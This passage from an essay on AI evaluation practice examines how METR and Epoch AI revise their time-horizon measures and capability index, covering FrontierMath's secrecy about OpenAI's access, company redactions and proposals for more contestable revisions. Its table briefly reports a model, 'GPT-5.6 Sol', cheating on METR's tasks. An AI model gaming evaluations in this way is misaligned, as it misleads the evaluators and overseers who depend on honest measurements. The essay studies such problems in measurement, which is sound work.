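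The FrontierMath case is more serious because of the secrecy about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's founders, said afterwards that the contract had prevented disclosure and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder to be open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. He also said that Epoch AI was withholding some problems from OpenAI to check the company's results. The secrecy is well documented, but OpenAI's suspected training on the problems is not. An Anthropic model led the corrected version when it came out in June 2026. This is some evidence that OpenAI had no lasting advantage, though Anthropic's model might have led by more if OpenAI had never seen any problems.

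Anthropic influenced METR's November 2026 report through its redactions. Companies have legitimate reasons to redact information, but readers can't tell whether they would have weighed the hidden evidence as METR did, and METR's own staff disagreed about it.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic expressed more confidence than in the private version that the speed-up from AI was below the company's safety threshold. An outside critic would have needed to see that difference.

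### Making revisions easier to contest

| Change | Published reason | Older results recalculated | Alternatives shown | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Yes | Apparently back to GPT-4 | The old series | Calculations, but few tasks |
| March 2026 correction | Yes | Yes | Eleven other curves | Calculations |
| Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | METR left the choice open | One model only | All three figures | Little about which attempts were cheating |
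| New scale for Epoch AI's index | Yes | Yes | None needed | Conversion |
| Best result at any setting | Yes | Yes | No | Published scores |
| Citation threshold | Not in the changelog | Unclear | No | Public database |

Arguments were most effective on statistical questions. Barry could explain what was wrong with the penalty and test its replacements on held-out data. Decisions about which tasks belong in the suite or which models are notable depended much more on staff judgement. Cheating is a mixed case, because further tests could show what the model can do without cheating, but people would still have to decide which achievement the chart is meant to record.

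The most poorly documented changes seem to matter least to the headline trends, which is somewhat reassuring. METR disclosed the choice that moved a time horizon more than twentyfold. But outsiders can judge the size of an undocumented change only if they notice it, and finding Epoch AI's new citation threshold required comparing two versions of its documentation.

Epoch AI could fix this by logging changes to its rules as well as its columns, giving the old rule, the new one, the reason and the effect on its main trends. It could also keep every past edition of its index available for download. Economists who study growth can look up both the GDP figure that officials first published and the revised one, so they can tell a change in the economy from a change in the statistics.

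METR could settle its main rule for cheating before it tests the next model, so that nobody could suspect it of choosing the rule to suit the result. It could still publish the other two figures, and do the same for older models wherever it has the records. For private tasks and disputed attempts, an outside reviewer who agreed to confidentiality could examine a random sample and publish how often they disagreed with METR. When a company redacts evidence, METR could state which of its conclusions the public evidence alone supports.

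These practices would take METR much more work than Epoch AI. Epoch AI calculates its index from existing scores, so it can easily recalculate it under another rule. METR has to rerun its tasks whenever it changes the suite, which takes about 1,000 attempts and at least one to two weeks for each model. Developers also retire old models, and METR may then be unable to test them on new tasks. An easier option would be to keep a small set of tasks unchanged and run every model on it alongside the current suite. If a trend sped up on the new tasks but not on the fixed ones, METR would have reason to suspect that the new tasks caused the change. This comparison would work until models began to solve the whole fixed set, when METR would need to phase in another.
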